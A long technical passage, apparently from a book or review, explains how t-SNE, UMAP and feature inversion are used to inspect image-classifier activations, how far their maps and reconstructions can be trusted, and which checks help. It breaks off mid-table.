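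The curve for the map has a heavy tail, which means it falls off slowly with distance. This deals with what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. Doubling the radius of a ten-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by 1,024, but doubling a disc's radius multiplies its area by only 4. A plane therefore has too little room for all the pictures at a moderate distance from a given picture. If the map used a bell curve too, many weak attractions would pull the pictures together in the middle. The heavy tail allows a moderate distance in activation space to become a long one on the map.

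Suppose that a leopard picture has three neighbours: another leopard at distance 1, a jaguar at 2 and a tabby cat at 3. For a perplexity of 2, the search settles on a width of about 1.155. The bell curve then gives weights of 0.687, 0.223 and 0.034, and dividing each by their sum gives the affinities in the table. Suppose also that the map currently has the three at distances 1, 2 and 3. The heavy-tailed weights are 1/2, 1/5 and 1/10, and dividing by their sum, 0.8, gives the map affinities. (For simplicity, the example uses one-way affinities and divides by the leopard's own total. The full method combines both directions and divides by the total over all pairs.)

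| Neighbour | Distance in activation space | Affinity there | Affinity on the current map | Map distance that would match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 1 | 0.727 | 0.625 | 1.0 |
| Jaguar | 2 | 0.236 | 0.250 | 2.3 |
| Tabby cat | 3 | 0.036 | 0.125 | 6.3 |

The divergence is about 0.05. To reduce it, the program pulls the other leopard closer, pushes the jaguar away slightly and pushes the tabby away strongly. With the leopard at distance 1, the affinities match exactly when the jaguar is at 2.3 and the tabby at 6.3. Even with this exact match, the tabby, which was originally three times as far away as the nearest leopard, is more than six times as far away on the map.

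With thousands of pictures, no perfect match exists, and the program starts from a random layout and improves it step by step. The two points in a pair attract each other if *p* is larger than *q* and repel each other if it is smaller. In their experiments, van der Maaten and Hinton used PCA to reduce the data to 30 dimensions, set the perplexity to 40 and ran 1,000 steps. For the first 50 steps they multiplied every *p* by 4, which pulls each cluster tightly together and leaves room for clusters to move past one another. They used the pictures' labels only to colour the points.

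### UMAP

*Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) treats UMAP as a relative of t-SNE that also arranges points by their neighbours. *UMAP* (2018) introduced the method, deriving it from topology but also describing it as two operations on a graph (a network of points joined by links).

The first operation builds the graph. The program finds the *k* nearest neighbours of each picture and links the picture to neighbour *j*, at distance *d*ⱼ, with a strength of

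*w*ⱼ = exp(−(*d*ⱼ − ρ) / σ),

where ρ is the distance to the nearest neighbour. The program chooses σ so that the *k* strengths add up to log₂ *k*. For the leopard with neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, the strengths are 1, 0.41 and 0.17, which add up to log₂ 3, or about 1.58. Because the formula subtracts ρ, distances of 11, 12 and 13 would give the same strengths. Even a picture unlike anything else in the collection therefore has a full-strength link to its nearest neighbour. If the two pictures in a pair give their link strengths *a* and *b*, the final strength is *a* + *b* − *ab*.

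The second operation lays out the graph. Linked pictures attract each other in proportion to the strength of the link. Each time the program applies an attraction, it also pushes one of the linked pictures away from a few others picked at random. This sampling makes UMAP faster than t-SNE, which sums over all pairs of pictures.

Users mainly adjust two UMAP settings, the number of neighbours (*k*) and the minimum distance. A larger *k* brings out broader structure but preserves less fine detail. The minimum distance controls how tightly points can pack together, and the UMAP paper calls this setting essentially aesthetic.

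When UMAP appeared, it was much faster than t-SNE. On a laptop, it mapped 70,000 pictures of handwritten digits in 87 seconds, compared with 1,450 seconds for a standard fast version of t-SNE and 292 seconds for a newer one. UMAP can also work directly on vectors with thousands of dimensions, whereas people usually shrink the vectors with PCA before running t-SNE.

UMAP layouts were also more stable than t-SNE layouts in the paper's test on a million blood cells, each with 17 measurements. A UMAP map of 5% of the cells matched the full UMAP map more closely than t-SNE maps of any sample size tested matched the full t-SNE map.

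*Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) repeats the common claim that UMAP preserves global structure better than t-SNE. The original UMAP paper says only that this "can be argued", and points to maps on which similar digits, such as 4, 7 and 9, form larger groups. The difference may be partly due to the starting layout. UMAP normally starts from a rough arrangement calculated from the whole graph, whereas van der Maaten and Hinton started t-SNE from random positions.

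### DeCAF and Karpathy's map

In *DeCAF* (2013), Donahue, Jia and colleagues trained their own copy of AlexNet and used t-SNE to compare its layers. They mapped the activations of the first pooling layer and of fc6 for the ImageNet validation pictures, which the network had not seen in training. A thousand colours, one per class, would be hard to tell apart, so they coloured the points by broader groups from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy.

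The groups formed clear clusters on the fc6 map but not on the map of the first pooling layer. Donahue and colleagues also mapped two kinds of hand-designed features: GIST, which summarises the overall layout of a scene, and LLC, which describes a picture by comparing its patches with a fixed set of examples. Both maps contained clusters, but these did not match the semantic groups. All four maps used the same pictures and colours, so the differences come from the features, although the comparison was by eye.

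They then computed fc6 activations for SUN-397, a set of scenes in 397 categories such as "abbey" and "diner". Indoor and outdoor scenes separated clearly on the map, even though the network had been trained to name objects. A classifier trained on the deep activations reached about 41% accuracy on these scenes, compared with 38.0% for the best earlier method, which combined many hand-designed features. This score is stronger evidence than the map, because the map could show two clear halves even if the activations separated the 397 categories poorly.

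Donahue and colleagues compared the layers more precisely by training two kinds of linear classifier on 30 pictures per category from Caltech-101, a set of pictures in about 100 object categories.

| Layer | Logistic regression | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional stage | 63.3% | 77.1% |
| fc6 | 84.3% | 84.8% |
| fc7 | 84.9% | 83.2% |

The best result, 86.9%, came from a support vector machine trained on fc6 activations, with half of them randomly dropped during training. Accuracy rises sharply from the convolutional layers to fc6, while fc6 and fc7 perform about equally well. The rise is much larger than the one Girshick and colleagues found between pool5 and fc6 in object detection, so the value of the fully connected layers depends on the task.

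The DeCAF paper also maps photographs of office objects taken with a webcam and with a better camera. With fc6 activations, pictures of scissors from both cameras formed a single cluster. With SURF, a hand-designed description of local patches, some of the scissors pictures lay among chairs and mugs. Consistent with the maps, a classifier trained only on pictures from the better camera scored 91.5% on webcam pictures with fc6 and 38.8% with SURF.

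In *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes*, Karpathy applied t-SNE to the fc7 activations of 50,000 ImageNet validation images and plotted the images instead of dots. One version puts each image at its exact position, which leaves gaps and overlaps. Another divides the map into a grid and fills every cell with the nearest image. The grid is easier to browse, but the original map is roughly circular, so images near the corners take up more space than they should.

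A third version adds seams between neighbouring cells, coloured by the distance between the two pictures' full 4,096-number vectors. Black seams join pictures that are close in activation space, while bright red seams join pictures that are far apart in that space but that t-SNE or the grid has put side by side. Without the seams, a viewer might look for a shared property that does not exist.

The seams show errors only between pictures that are adjacent on the map. If two close neighbours in activation space have ended up on opposite sides of the map, finding them requires a nearest-neighbour search in the full space.

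### Comparing layers and networks

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks*, made t-SNE maps of image patches instead of whole images. They used two convolutional layers of a 16-layer VGG network, and each patch covered the receptive field of one position. In the map for the earlier layer, c4_1, neighbouring patches shared a texture or a simple shape. The three regions enlarged in the paper show slanted lines and arcs, animal fur, and water. In the map for the last convolutional layer, c5_3, the enlarged regions show cars, insects and dog faces.

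This fits a progression from texture to objects, but the c4_1 patches are also smaller, at 60 pixels wide compared with 196 for c5_3. A c4_1 patch will often contain fur without a face, so even a person sorting these patches by hand might group them by texture. The enlarged regions were also selected, and the paper doesn't measure how typical they are.

Webb, Lei and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network*, avoided the problem of patch size by mapping whole images at every layer. Their network distinguished two types of white blood cell with 95% accuracy. For each image, they flattened a layer's grid of activations into a single vector, then used UMAP to map the vectors. One group of neutrophils was already separate in the first layer's map, probably because those cells look visibly different. The two cell types were well separated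 from the seventh layer onwards, so Webb and colleagues suspected that some later layers were unnecessary. Removing those layers and retraining the network would test this, since a later layer can improve classification without changing the map much.

A map of an untrained network provides a baseline for the map of a trained one. Birchfield made both maps for a small classifier of cats and automobiles, applying t-SNE with a perplexity of 15 to the 16 activations in its penultimate layer. The trained network's map had two visible groups, while the classes looked thoroughly mixed on the untrained network's map. On the trained network's map, 78% of points had the same label as their nearest neighbour, compared with about 62% on the untrained network's map.

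With two classes of equal size, chance would score about 50%. The untrained network's map therefore contained some information about the classes that was not apparent by eye, and training raised the score by 16 percentage points. Random filters still respond to colour and brightness, which could help tell a cat from a car. Donahue and colleagues similarly found that an AlexNet with random weights produced features about as useful as traditional hand-designed ones.

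The count measures the map, which can differ from the activation space. When Van der Maaten and Hinton classified handwritten digits by their single nearest neighbour, the error rate was 5.75% using the original pixels and 5.13% using a t-SNE map, so the map separated the classes slightly more cleanly than the pixels did.

### What a reader can take from a map

A t-SNE or UMAP map is most useful for finding groups of similar pictures that nobody thought to search for. If a patch of the map contains only spotted cats, the network probably gives them similar activations, and a nearest-neighbour search can confirm this. A picture in the wrong group may have a bad label or an unusual background. Group sizes and the distances between groups are much less reliable, and *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* warns that such maps are easy to misread.

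The map also depends on the choice of layer and pictures. Semantic groups can appear in a map of one layer and be absent from a map of another, as in the DeCAF maps. On the set of 1,485 paintings, the second component of the painting-trained VGG had a correlation of 0.53 with date. On a set of 62,000 paintings, weighted towards the twentieth century, the first two components had correlations of only about −0.15 with date, and the third and fifth had the strongest correlations. A two-dimensional PCA map of the larger set would have hidden most of the chronology, although the network still represented it.

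The next step is to preprocess the vectors. Donahue and colleagues used a random projection to reduce the LLC features from about 16,000 dimensions to 512, and the painting study used activations from before the ReLU, which include negative numbers. In many collections, rescaling the vectors to length 1 would change which vectors are neighbours, and therefore change the map.

The settings can even create groups that are not in the data. The UMAP paper demonstrates this with points scattered evenly through a cube. With a small *k*, UMAP turned chance variations in density into apparent structure. Random starts also make maps differ between runs, and van der Maaten and Hinton consider it acceptable to run such a method several times and choose the best map. A published map may therefore be the tidiest of several. An easy check is to make a second map with a different seed and perplexity.

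Colour doesn't change where the points sit, but it affects what people notice. The same layout can look orderly when coloured by indoor and outdoor scenes and chaotic when coloured by 397 categories. Webb and colleagues darkened the misclassified cells and scaled each point by the network's certainty, which made it easier to see where the errors gathered. They also drew a boundary between the two predicted classes, estimated from the three nearest points on the map. It shows roughly where the predictions change on the map, while the network's actual boundary lies in the full activation space.

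## Can the clusters and distances on a map be trusted?

If a network's activation vectors form groups that are far enough apart, t-SNE provably draws them as separate islands. But islands on a t-SNE map do not prove that the groups are far apart, so they only suggest that the network divides pictures into distinct groups.

### When real clusters appear

In 2018, Arora, Hu and Kothari proved a general guarantee that t-SNE keeps clusters apart. According to the summary in *EmbedOR* (Saidi, Hickok and colleagues, 2025), the guarantee requires all distances within a cluster to be close to a single value and every distance between clusters to be much larger. Two members of a cluster are then at most half as far apart on the map as either is from any point outside the cluster.

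These conditions are strict, and many simple datasets with obvious clusters fail them. The proof is also for a version of t-SNE that differs from the standard software. Saidi and colleagues know of no significant guarantee for UMAP.

t-SNE can therefore fail to show real clusters. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) reports that earlier researchers found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to display even after reasonable tuning. Those datasets did not meet the conditions of the 2018 theorem.

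### The same map from different data

Bergam and colleagues studied the converse: what a map reveals about the data behind it. They measured the separation of clusters with the silhouette score. If *a* is a point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster, and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, the point's score is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*).

The average silhouette score over all points is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 for clusters with almost no gap between them. Bergam and colleagues proved that for any clustered dataset, there is another with an average score arbitrarily close to 0 and exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity.

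The proof rests on a cancellation in the affinity formula. Suppose we add a constant *C* to every squared distance. Each term in the formula becomes

exp(−(*d*² + *C*) / 2σ²) = exp(−*C* / 2σ²) × exp(−*d*² / 2σ²).

The factor exp(−*C* / 2σ²) is the same for every neighbour. It multiplies the top of the fraction and every term in the sum at the bottom, so it cancels. Each width σ therefore gives the same affinities as before, and the search for the width that matches the chosen perplexity finds the same one. From the same starting layout, t-SNE then produces the same map.

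The leopard picture from the previous section had neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3. The table shows what happens when *C* is 100.

| Neighbour | Distance | Squared distance | Squared distance plus 100 | New distance | Affinity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 1 | 1 | 101 | 10.05 | 0.727 |
| Jaguar | 2 | 4 | 104 | 10.20 | 0.236 |
| Tabby cat | 3 | 9 | 109 | 10.44 | 0.036 |

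Before the change, the tabby is three times as far from the leopard as the other leopard is. Afterwards it is only 4% farther than the other leopard, yet t-SNE treats the two cases identically. If each kind of cat is a cluster, the leopard's silhouette score falls from 0.50 to about 0.015.

Points with these new distances exist. We can build them by giving each picture its own new axis and moving it √50, or about 7.07, along that axis. Any two pictures then differ by √50 along each of two new axes, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance. Real activation vectors don't have a separate axis for each picture, but random variation spread over thousands of units has a similar effect because it adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance.

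The cancellation is therefore useful as well as misleading. Bergam and colleagues point out that it may filter out high-dimensional noise, so a map can show a real pattern that the noise would otherwise hide. But readers can't tell from the map how large the noise is compared with the pattern.

Adding the same constant to every squared distance between pictures doesn't change the order of the distances, so a Euclidean nearest-neighbour search returns the same list before and after. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this on measurements of 2,638 cells, with 50 numbers per cell. They built an "impostor" dataset in which all the distances were nearly equal but had the same ranking as in the original. Its t-SNE map was hard to tell from the original map.

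Running PCA before t-SNE, as is usual, breaks the exact cancellation. But when Bergam and colleagues tested this on 1,000 points from two clusters in 100 dimensions, they could still produce similar maps from datasets with very different silhouette scores.

UMAP produces nearly the same cancellation because it subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour. For the leopard, the link strengths change only from 1, 0.41 and 0.17 to 1, 0.46 and 0.13. On the impostor cells, UMAP produced much the same clusters but in different positions.

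### Different maps from similar data

Multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't affect t-SNE either, since the widths grow in proportion. Combined with the constant shift, this scaling can bring the distances between points in any dataset as close to equal as we like without changing its possible maps. Two datasets with completely different maps can therefore be made almost identical and still keep their different maps. Bergam and colleagues produced very different t-SNE maps from sets of 200 points whose squared distances differed by no more than about 1%. UMAP was just as unstable on the same sets.

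Adding a single point to a dataset can hide its clusters in a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters clearly. When they added one point at the mean of the others, the clusters disappeared from the map. The same happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points, while the PCA map barely changed. One added point had a weaker effect on UMAP.

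The added point is an extreme hub. It lies at the centre of the data, so it is the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. It receives a large share of their affinity, which leaves less for members of their own cluster.

Most new points are much less disruptive. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) compares maps made with and without one additional point, on simulated and real data. The differences were small and generally shrank as the datasets grew. Adding one photograph is therefore unlikely to greatly change a map of 50,000. But the VGG16 measurements showed that image classifiers do have hubs, so it is worth removing the strongest ones and redrawing the map.

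### Outliers

A picture unlike any other should sit far from the rest of the map, but t-SNE can't put it there. A picture's one-way affinities for the others always add up to 1, however far away they are, whereas a distant point on the map would have almost no affinity with anything. To reduce this mismatch, t-SNE pulls the point back towards the others.

Bergam and colleagues proved that, whatever the data, the gap between one point and all the rest on a finished t-SNE map of a large collection can be at most about 3.27 times the width of the rest (or 3.27 units, if the rest is less than one unit wide). In practice, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times the width. In one test, they mapped 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the frauds apart, but t-SNE mixed them with the ordinary records. UMAP also hides outliers, tending to place them inside clusters,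 whereas t-SNE often leaves them at the edge.

A damaged photograph, or one of an object from an unfamiliar category, could appear in a cluster of ordinary images. Its distance to its nearest neighbours in the full activation space is a better sign that it is unusual than its position on the map.

### Neighbourhoods that no flat map can preserve

Some errors are unavoidable whatever the method. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, start from a list of which points are neighbours. A map preserves the list if all neighbours are closer together than a single cut-off distance and all other pairs are at least that far apart. They also consider looser versions in which the two ranges of distances overlap.

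They proved that, for almost all possible lists of neighbours among *n* points, the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of *n*, even in the looser versions. For the strict version in ordinary space, the number is at least *n*/15 − 1/4, which is more than 3,300 dimensions for 50,000 pictures.

Here, "almost all" means almost all possible lists, counted equally, as if a coin toss decided whether each pair of pictures were neighbours. The neighbours of real pictures are far more orderly, and usually few. Snoeck and colleagues therefore also analysed lists in which every point has the same small number of neighbours. The strict version then needs far fewer dimensions, but for most such lists the number still grows with *n*, nearly as fast as the logarithm.

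The underlying obstacle occurs in classifier activations. If a hub has six neighbours, none of which are neighbours of one another, a flat map must place all six within the cut-off distance of the hub but farther than that from each other. A plane has room for only five such points. In VGG16, the 1% of pictures that appeared most often were each in about 63 lists of five nearest neighbours. Each list that includes a hub has room for only four other pictures, so the 63 pictures whose lists include it have at most 252 links among them. By Turán's theorem, a standard result about graphs, at least seven of those pictures have no links to one another, so no flat map can show the hub's neighbourhood without error.

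This is consistent with the guarantee for well-separated clusters, because a map can show the clusters correctly while scrambling the neighbours inside them. Snoeck and colleagues leave open how large a share of neighbourhoods a plane can preserve, and whether data near a smooth, low-dimensional surface would be easier to map.

### How far maps pull neighbours apart

Saidi and colleagues measured how often t-SNE and UMAP separate points that belong together. They linked each point to its 15 nearest neighbours, then adjusted the lengths so that a link is short if its ends share many neighbours and long if it is the only link between two neighbourhoods. They took the shortest third of links and measured their length on each map, in standard deviations from the average. A more negative number means the linked points are closer together on the map. EmbedOR is their own mapping method.

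| Data | UMAP | t-SNE | EmbedOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | −0.28 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | −0.28 | −0.45 | −0.48 |
| Developing stem cells | −0.37 | −0.23 | −0.62 |
| Retinal cells | −0.19 | −0.24 | −0.27 |
| Chimpanzee brain organoids | −0.29 | −0.43 | −0.44 |

UMAP stretched the short links more than t-SNE did on four of the five datasets. On the digits, UMAP put the 1s far from the 4s and the 7s, although many short links joined them. Both methods broke the continuous development of the stem cells into pieces.

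The comparison favours EmbedOR because it scores every map on the measure of closeness that EmbedOR is designed to preserve. Even so, t-SNE did equally well on the digits. The two image datasets also use raw pixels, so we can't infer from these scores how badly a map of fc7 would tear.

De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, compared methods using more neutral measures on one text, two cell and one genetic dataset. t-SNE preserved the largest share of each point's ten nearest neighbours. PCA and multidimensional scaling, which tries to reproduce all distances, had the highest correlation between distances in the data and on the map. A map that preserves neighbours well can therefore preserve distances poorly, and vice versa.

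Distinct clusters can also hide mixtures. On a t-SNE or UMAP map of genetic data, a person with parents from two continents may appear inside one continent's cluster instead of between the two. Similarly, a photograph containing both a cat and a dog could appear inside just one animal's cluster.

### The dispute over using such maps

De Bodt and colleagues defend the maps as tools for exploration, comparing them to microscopes. They found unexpected groups of retracted papers in their own maps, and other maps have exposed duplicates and wrong labels. They are responding to critics who have likened the maps to art or reading tea leaves and want researchers to give them up entirely.

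Both sides accept that the maps distort, and de Bodt and colleagues say that a map should never support a definitive claim. Much of the disagreement is about whether people can look at a vivid map without believing it. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) gives the critics some support, finding that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business frequently use such plots to confirm ideas as well as to find them, in ways that may lead to bias. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021), a mathematical analysis of UMAP, likewise recommends experiments to test any insight from a UMAP map.

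### Do these results apply to image classifiers?

The cancellation follows from the algebra, so it applies to fc7 activations as much as to cell data. Whether it is misleading depends on the distances between activations. The clusters reflect a real gap if pictures of the same class are much closer together than pictures of different classes, but if all distances are nearly equal, the map makes a small difference look large.

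Neural collapse produces the first situation for training pictures in the penultimate layer, much as the 2018 theorem requires. The clusters on the map are then real, but their arrangement means little, because collapsed classes are all about equally far apart and a flat map can't show more than three classes that way. Collapse is weaker for held-out pictures and in earlier layers, so in those maps the gaps between clusters also need checking.

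There are few direct tests on image networks. The coloured seams on Karpathy's map of fc7 can be used to check adjacent pictures but not whole clusters. *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (Tuononen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a direct test by clustering the activations of a ResNet-50 without first making a map. It used HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups and leaves scattered points unassigned. With settings recommended in earlier work, HDBSCAN left 73% to 95% of the pictures outside any cluster.

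This result is a reason not to assume that every island on a map is a dense, isolated group in the layer. It is weaker evidence against the maps themselves, because Tuononen and colleagues did not compare the clusters with a map of the same activations. The result also depends on the settings, because a different rule for selecting clusters left fewer pictures unassigned. A ResNet-50 can also classify pictures well without dense groups, since its last layer only has to draw boundaries between classes.

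They also studied a network that decodes radio signals. Nearly all its activations fell into one large cluster, and scores for cluster quality in the full space were near zero. Here, a UMAP map of the same layer agreed with the scores, showing a continuous band ordered by signal-to-noise ratio. But when they used UMAP to reduce the activations before clustering them, the results varied erratically with the settings. Some settings assigned almost every sample to a cluster, while others left out more samples than clustering without UMAP did.

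### Checks before reading a map

**Redrawing the map** with several random seeds and perplexities will expose groups that arise by accident, and a PCA map distorts the data differently. But agreement between t-SNE maps can't show that the clusters are well separated, because adding a constant to all the squared distances between points doesn't affect the t-SNE map at any perplexity.

**Preserved neighbours.** This check compares each picture's ten nearest neighbours in the full activation space with its ten nearest on the map, and measures the share that appears in both lists. With 5,000 pictures, a random layout would average about 0.2%. De Bodt and colleagues note that the best achievable score for a dataset is usually unknown, so the score is most useful for comparing maps. Scores for individual pictures show which regions are unreliable, and *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, 2020) presents an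 interactive tool for inspecting them. This check also misses exaggerated gaps, because the constant shift doesn't change the order of neighbours.

**Clusters should be scored in the full space.** The leopard's fall from 0.50 to 0.015 shows that the silhouette score detects a constant shift. The groups should come from class labels or from clustering the activations. If someone picks a group by eye on the map, it is better to test it on new pictures, because testing it on the same ones is partly circular. A low score means the gap between groups is small compared with the spread within them, but a linear probe may still separate the groups.

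Saidi and colleagues drew links on finished maps between pictures that are close together in the original space. A long link marks two pictures that the mapping method has pulled apart. The seams in Karpathy's maps show the opposite error, where pictures that are far apart in the original space end up side by side.

One check is to **map an untrained network** with the same design but random weights, using the same pictures and settings. If similar clusters appear, they may not come from anything the network learned. Scoring both maps is safer than judging them by eye, as Birchfield's comparison showed.

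## How much of the image survives in the deepest layers?

Retrieval and maps compare a picture's activations with those of other pictures. Feature inversion is used to reconstruct an image from only one activation vector. The two main inversion methods produced very different images from the same AlexNet layers, so what a reconstruction reveals about a layer depends on the method. For example, a reconstruction that shows a red fox facing left is not enough on its own to establish that the layer still contains the colour and the direction.

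### Searching for an image with matching activations

Mahendran and Vedaldi treat inversion as a search. Let Φ₀ be the target activation vector and Φ(*x*) the vector that the network computes for a candidate image *x*. Leaving out a scaling factor, the search minimises

|Φ(*x*) − Φ₀|² / |Φ₀|² + λ₁*R*₁(*x*) + λ₂*R*₂(*x*).

The first term measures how far the candidate's activations are from the target. The other two are penalties that favour natural-looking images. *R*₁ sums the sixth powers of the pixel values after subtracting the average, which discourages extreme values. *R*₂ sums the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle. The two λs set the strength of the penalties.

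The search starts from random noise. At each step, the program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the total, then adjusts all the pixels to reduce it. The program uses no information about the original photograph except the activation vector.

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of AlexNet for 100 photographs from outside the training set. They measured the error as the distance between the reconstruction's activations and the target activations, divided by the average distance between the activations of two of the 100 photographs. The table gives the errors for their weakest smoothness penalty and for one 100 times stronger.

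| Layer (after ReLU, except fc8) | Weakest penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11.3% | 45.2% |
| conv5 | 15.6% | 20.1% |
| fc6 | 15.8% | 18.7% |
| fc7 | 10.5% | 15.5% |
| fc8 | 5.3% | 8.5% |

They preferred a weak penalty for the early layers and the strongest from conv5 onwards. With these choices the error rarely exceeded 20%, and at fc8 it was 8.5%.

A reconstruction can closely match the original image's activations without looking like the original. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers were recognisable photographs that became fuzzier with depth. Those from the fully connected layers contained rearranged parts of the original. For example, reconstructions of a flamingo from fc7 and fc8 showed several flamingos, or pieces of them, in different places and sizes. With a much weaker penalty, the activations still matched very closely, but the images barely looked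 natural.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, checked whether such odd images were just failed searches. With a suitable penalty for each layer, AlexNet gave the reconstruction the same label as the original more than 80% of the time in most cases. They also showed pairs of reconstructions to 13 people and asked which was easier to understand. At every layer tested, people preferred reconstructions made with at least some penalty, and for the deepest layers they preferred a strong one. The penalty makes the images easier to read but also adds some of the smoothness a viewer sees.

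### Training a network to predict the image

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network, a decoder, to predict the original image from its activations. If *x*ᵢ is a training image, φᵢ its activation vector and *f* the decoder with weights *w*, training minimises

Σᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *f*(φᵢ, *w*)|².

The best possible output for a given vector is the average of all the natural images that could have produced that vector, weighted by how likely each one is. The average is blurred wherever those images differ.

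Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each layer of a near-copy of AlexNet on the ImageNet training images. The fc8 decoder passes the 1,000 logits through three fully connected layers, then enlarges the result to 128 × 128 pixels in five steps. Training is slow, but a trained decoder takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with about 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search.

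Dosovitskiy and Brox measured the error as the distance in pixel values between the reconstruction and the original, divided by the average distance between two test images. This error roughly doubled from conv5 (after pooling) to fc6. Even the reconstructions from fc8, though blurry, kept the colours and the rough position of large objects.

Part of the loss could be due to size, since fc6 has fewer than half as many activations as the pooled conv5 maps. To test this, Dosovitskiy and Brox let the AlexNet weights change as well, so that the whole system learned to reproduce images. The errors for the higher layers fell sharply, and the reconstructions from conv5 became almost perfect. Layers of the same size can therefore hold much more of the image than AlexNet's do, so much of the loss comes from training the network to classify.

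### Why the two methods disagree

Dosovitskiy and Brox noted that the search's reconstructions from the higher layers completely lost colour and position, whereas their own decoder recovered both. The two methods are used to answer different questions.

Suppose two equally common photographs produce identical activations, and one pixel has brightness 0 in the first and 100 in the second. If the decoder outputs 100, its squared error is 0 half the time and 10,000 the other half, or 5,000 on average. If it outputs 50, the error is always 2,500, so training pushes it towards 50. The search can return either photograph rather than an average, because both have zero error in activation space. The averaged image may have quite different activations, so it could be a poor result for the search even though it is the best one for the decoder.

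The search produces one of the images whose activations nearly match the original's, while the decoder produces a best estimate of the original. Mahendran and Vedaldi measure the error in activation space because they want images that differ from the original but have the same activations. The differences show what information the layer discards.

The search can also return images that don't resemble real photographs. A certain pattern of activations might nearly always go with a pink bird on the left in real photographs, but many other smooth images could produce the same pattern, including a scatter of wings and necks in the wrong colours. The match is also only approximate, so some information about colour may lie in the unmatched 8.5% to 20%.

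The decoder has the opposite weakness, because it learns what photographs usually look like. Dosovitskiy and Brox showed this with HOG, a hand-designed description of edges that they computed from greyscale pictures. The decoder often coloured the sky, sea and grass correctly even though its input contained no colour. Green grass in a reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the activations contain the colour green.

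A better test is to change only the colour. Dosovitskiy and Brox made green and blue versions of a photograph of a red apple, then reconstructed all three images from fc8. The reconstructions had the correct colours. A decoder relying only on the usual colour of apples could not have produced a blue one, so fc8 must carry information about colour.

### Which activations carry the information?

Dosovitskiy and Brox then altered the activation vectors before decoding them. In one test, they replaced every non-zero activation with the same positive number, chosen to keep the vector's length unchanged. This left only the pattern of active units. The reconstructions hardly changed for fc7, and especially for fc6.

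An on-off pattern over 4,096 units contains at most 4,096 bits, so 512 bytes are enough to hold nearly everything the decoder could recover from fc6. The rest of the reconstruction comes from what the decoder learned about photographs in training.

Switching off a random half of the units did more damage than discarding the exact values. When Dosovitskiy and Brox combined the two changes, switching off the weaker half of the active units in fc6 or fc7 and then flattening the values caused only a small loss, while switching off a random half caused a substantial one. The size of an activation may thus indicate how important the unit is, even though the decoder hardly needs the exact value.

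The networks that the researchers had trained to reproduce images did not show the on-off code and were very sensitive to such changes. The researchers attribute the code to training for classification with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The code may not carry over to later classifiers. In a ResNet, for example, each penultimate activation is an average over a whole feature map, so it is exactly zero only if the channel is inactive everywhere.

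Setting the five largest logits in fc8 to zero made little difference to the reconstruction, so most of the recoverable detail is in the scores of the lower-scoring categories. This makes sense if those scores reflect visual resemblance. A red apple and a green one may have the same top label, but the red one might score higher for "strawberry" and the green one for "tennis ball". A decoder can combine hundreds of these small differences to reconstruct the image.

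### Reconstructions from newer classifiers

Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, applied both AlexNet methods to the deepest feature maps of two ResNets, a DenseNet and a ConvNeXt. On ImageNet, the search's images scored 6 to 9 for structural similarity to the originals and the decoder's scored 12 to 19, on a scale where identical images score 100. The search was not designed to reproduce the original image, so its low score does not mean it failed at its purpose.

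Shu's own method scored 35 to 43, but it uses more than the deepest activations. It sends a signal backwards through the network using derivatives calculated at the original image, and these derivatives carry details of the image that the final layer may have lost.

Other researchers use image generators, which produce sharp pictures where a plain decoder produces blur. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, trained one on the logits of two ResNet-152 networks and an Inception v3. The generator also takes random noise as input, so the same logits can give many pictures. Changing the noise made small changes to pose, size and position, and could move a dog's body from one side of its face to the other, but it generally preserved colours, textures and backgrounds. Mirrored versions were common and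 upside-down ones uncommon, as expected from classifiers trained on mirrored pictures.

Resampling the noise partly shows which details come from the generator. Details that change between samples cannot come from the activations, but those that stay the same may come from either source, because the generator may always draw certain things, such as green grass.

In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) reconstructed images from a classifier's final feature maps. They used a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps. The model could already make realistic pictures from text, and they trained an add-on to steer it with the feature maps. They made 10,000 reconstructions for each of three classifiers and ran each one back through the classifier it came from. For comparison, they also trained versions that received only the averaged maps, which form the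 penultimate layer.

| | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | SwinV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of activations (cosine), from full maps | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
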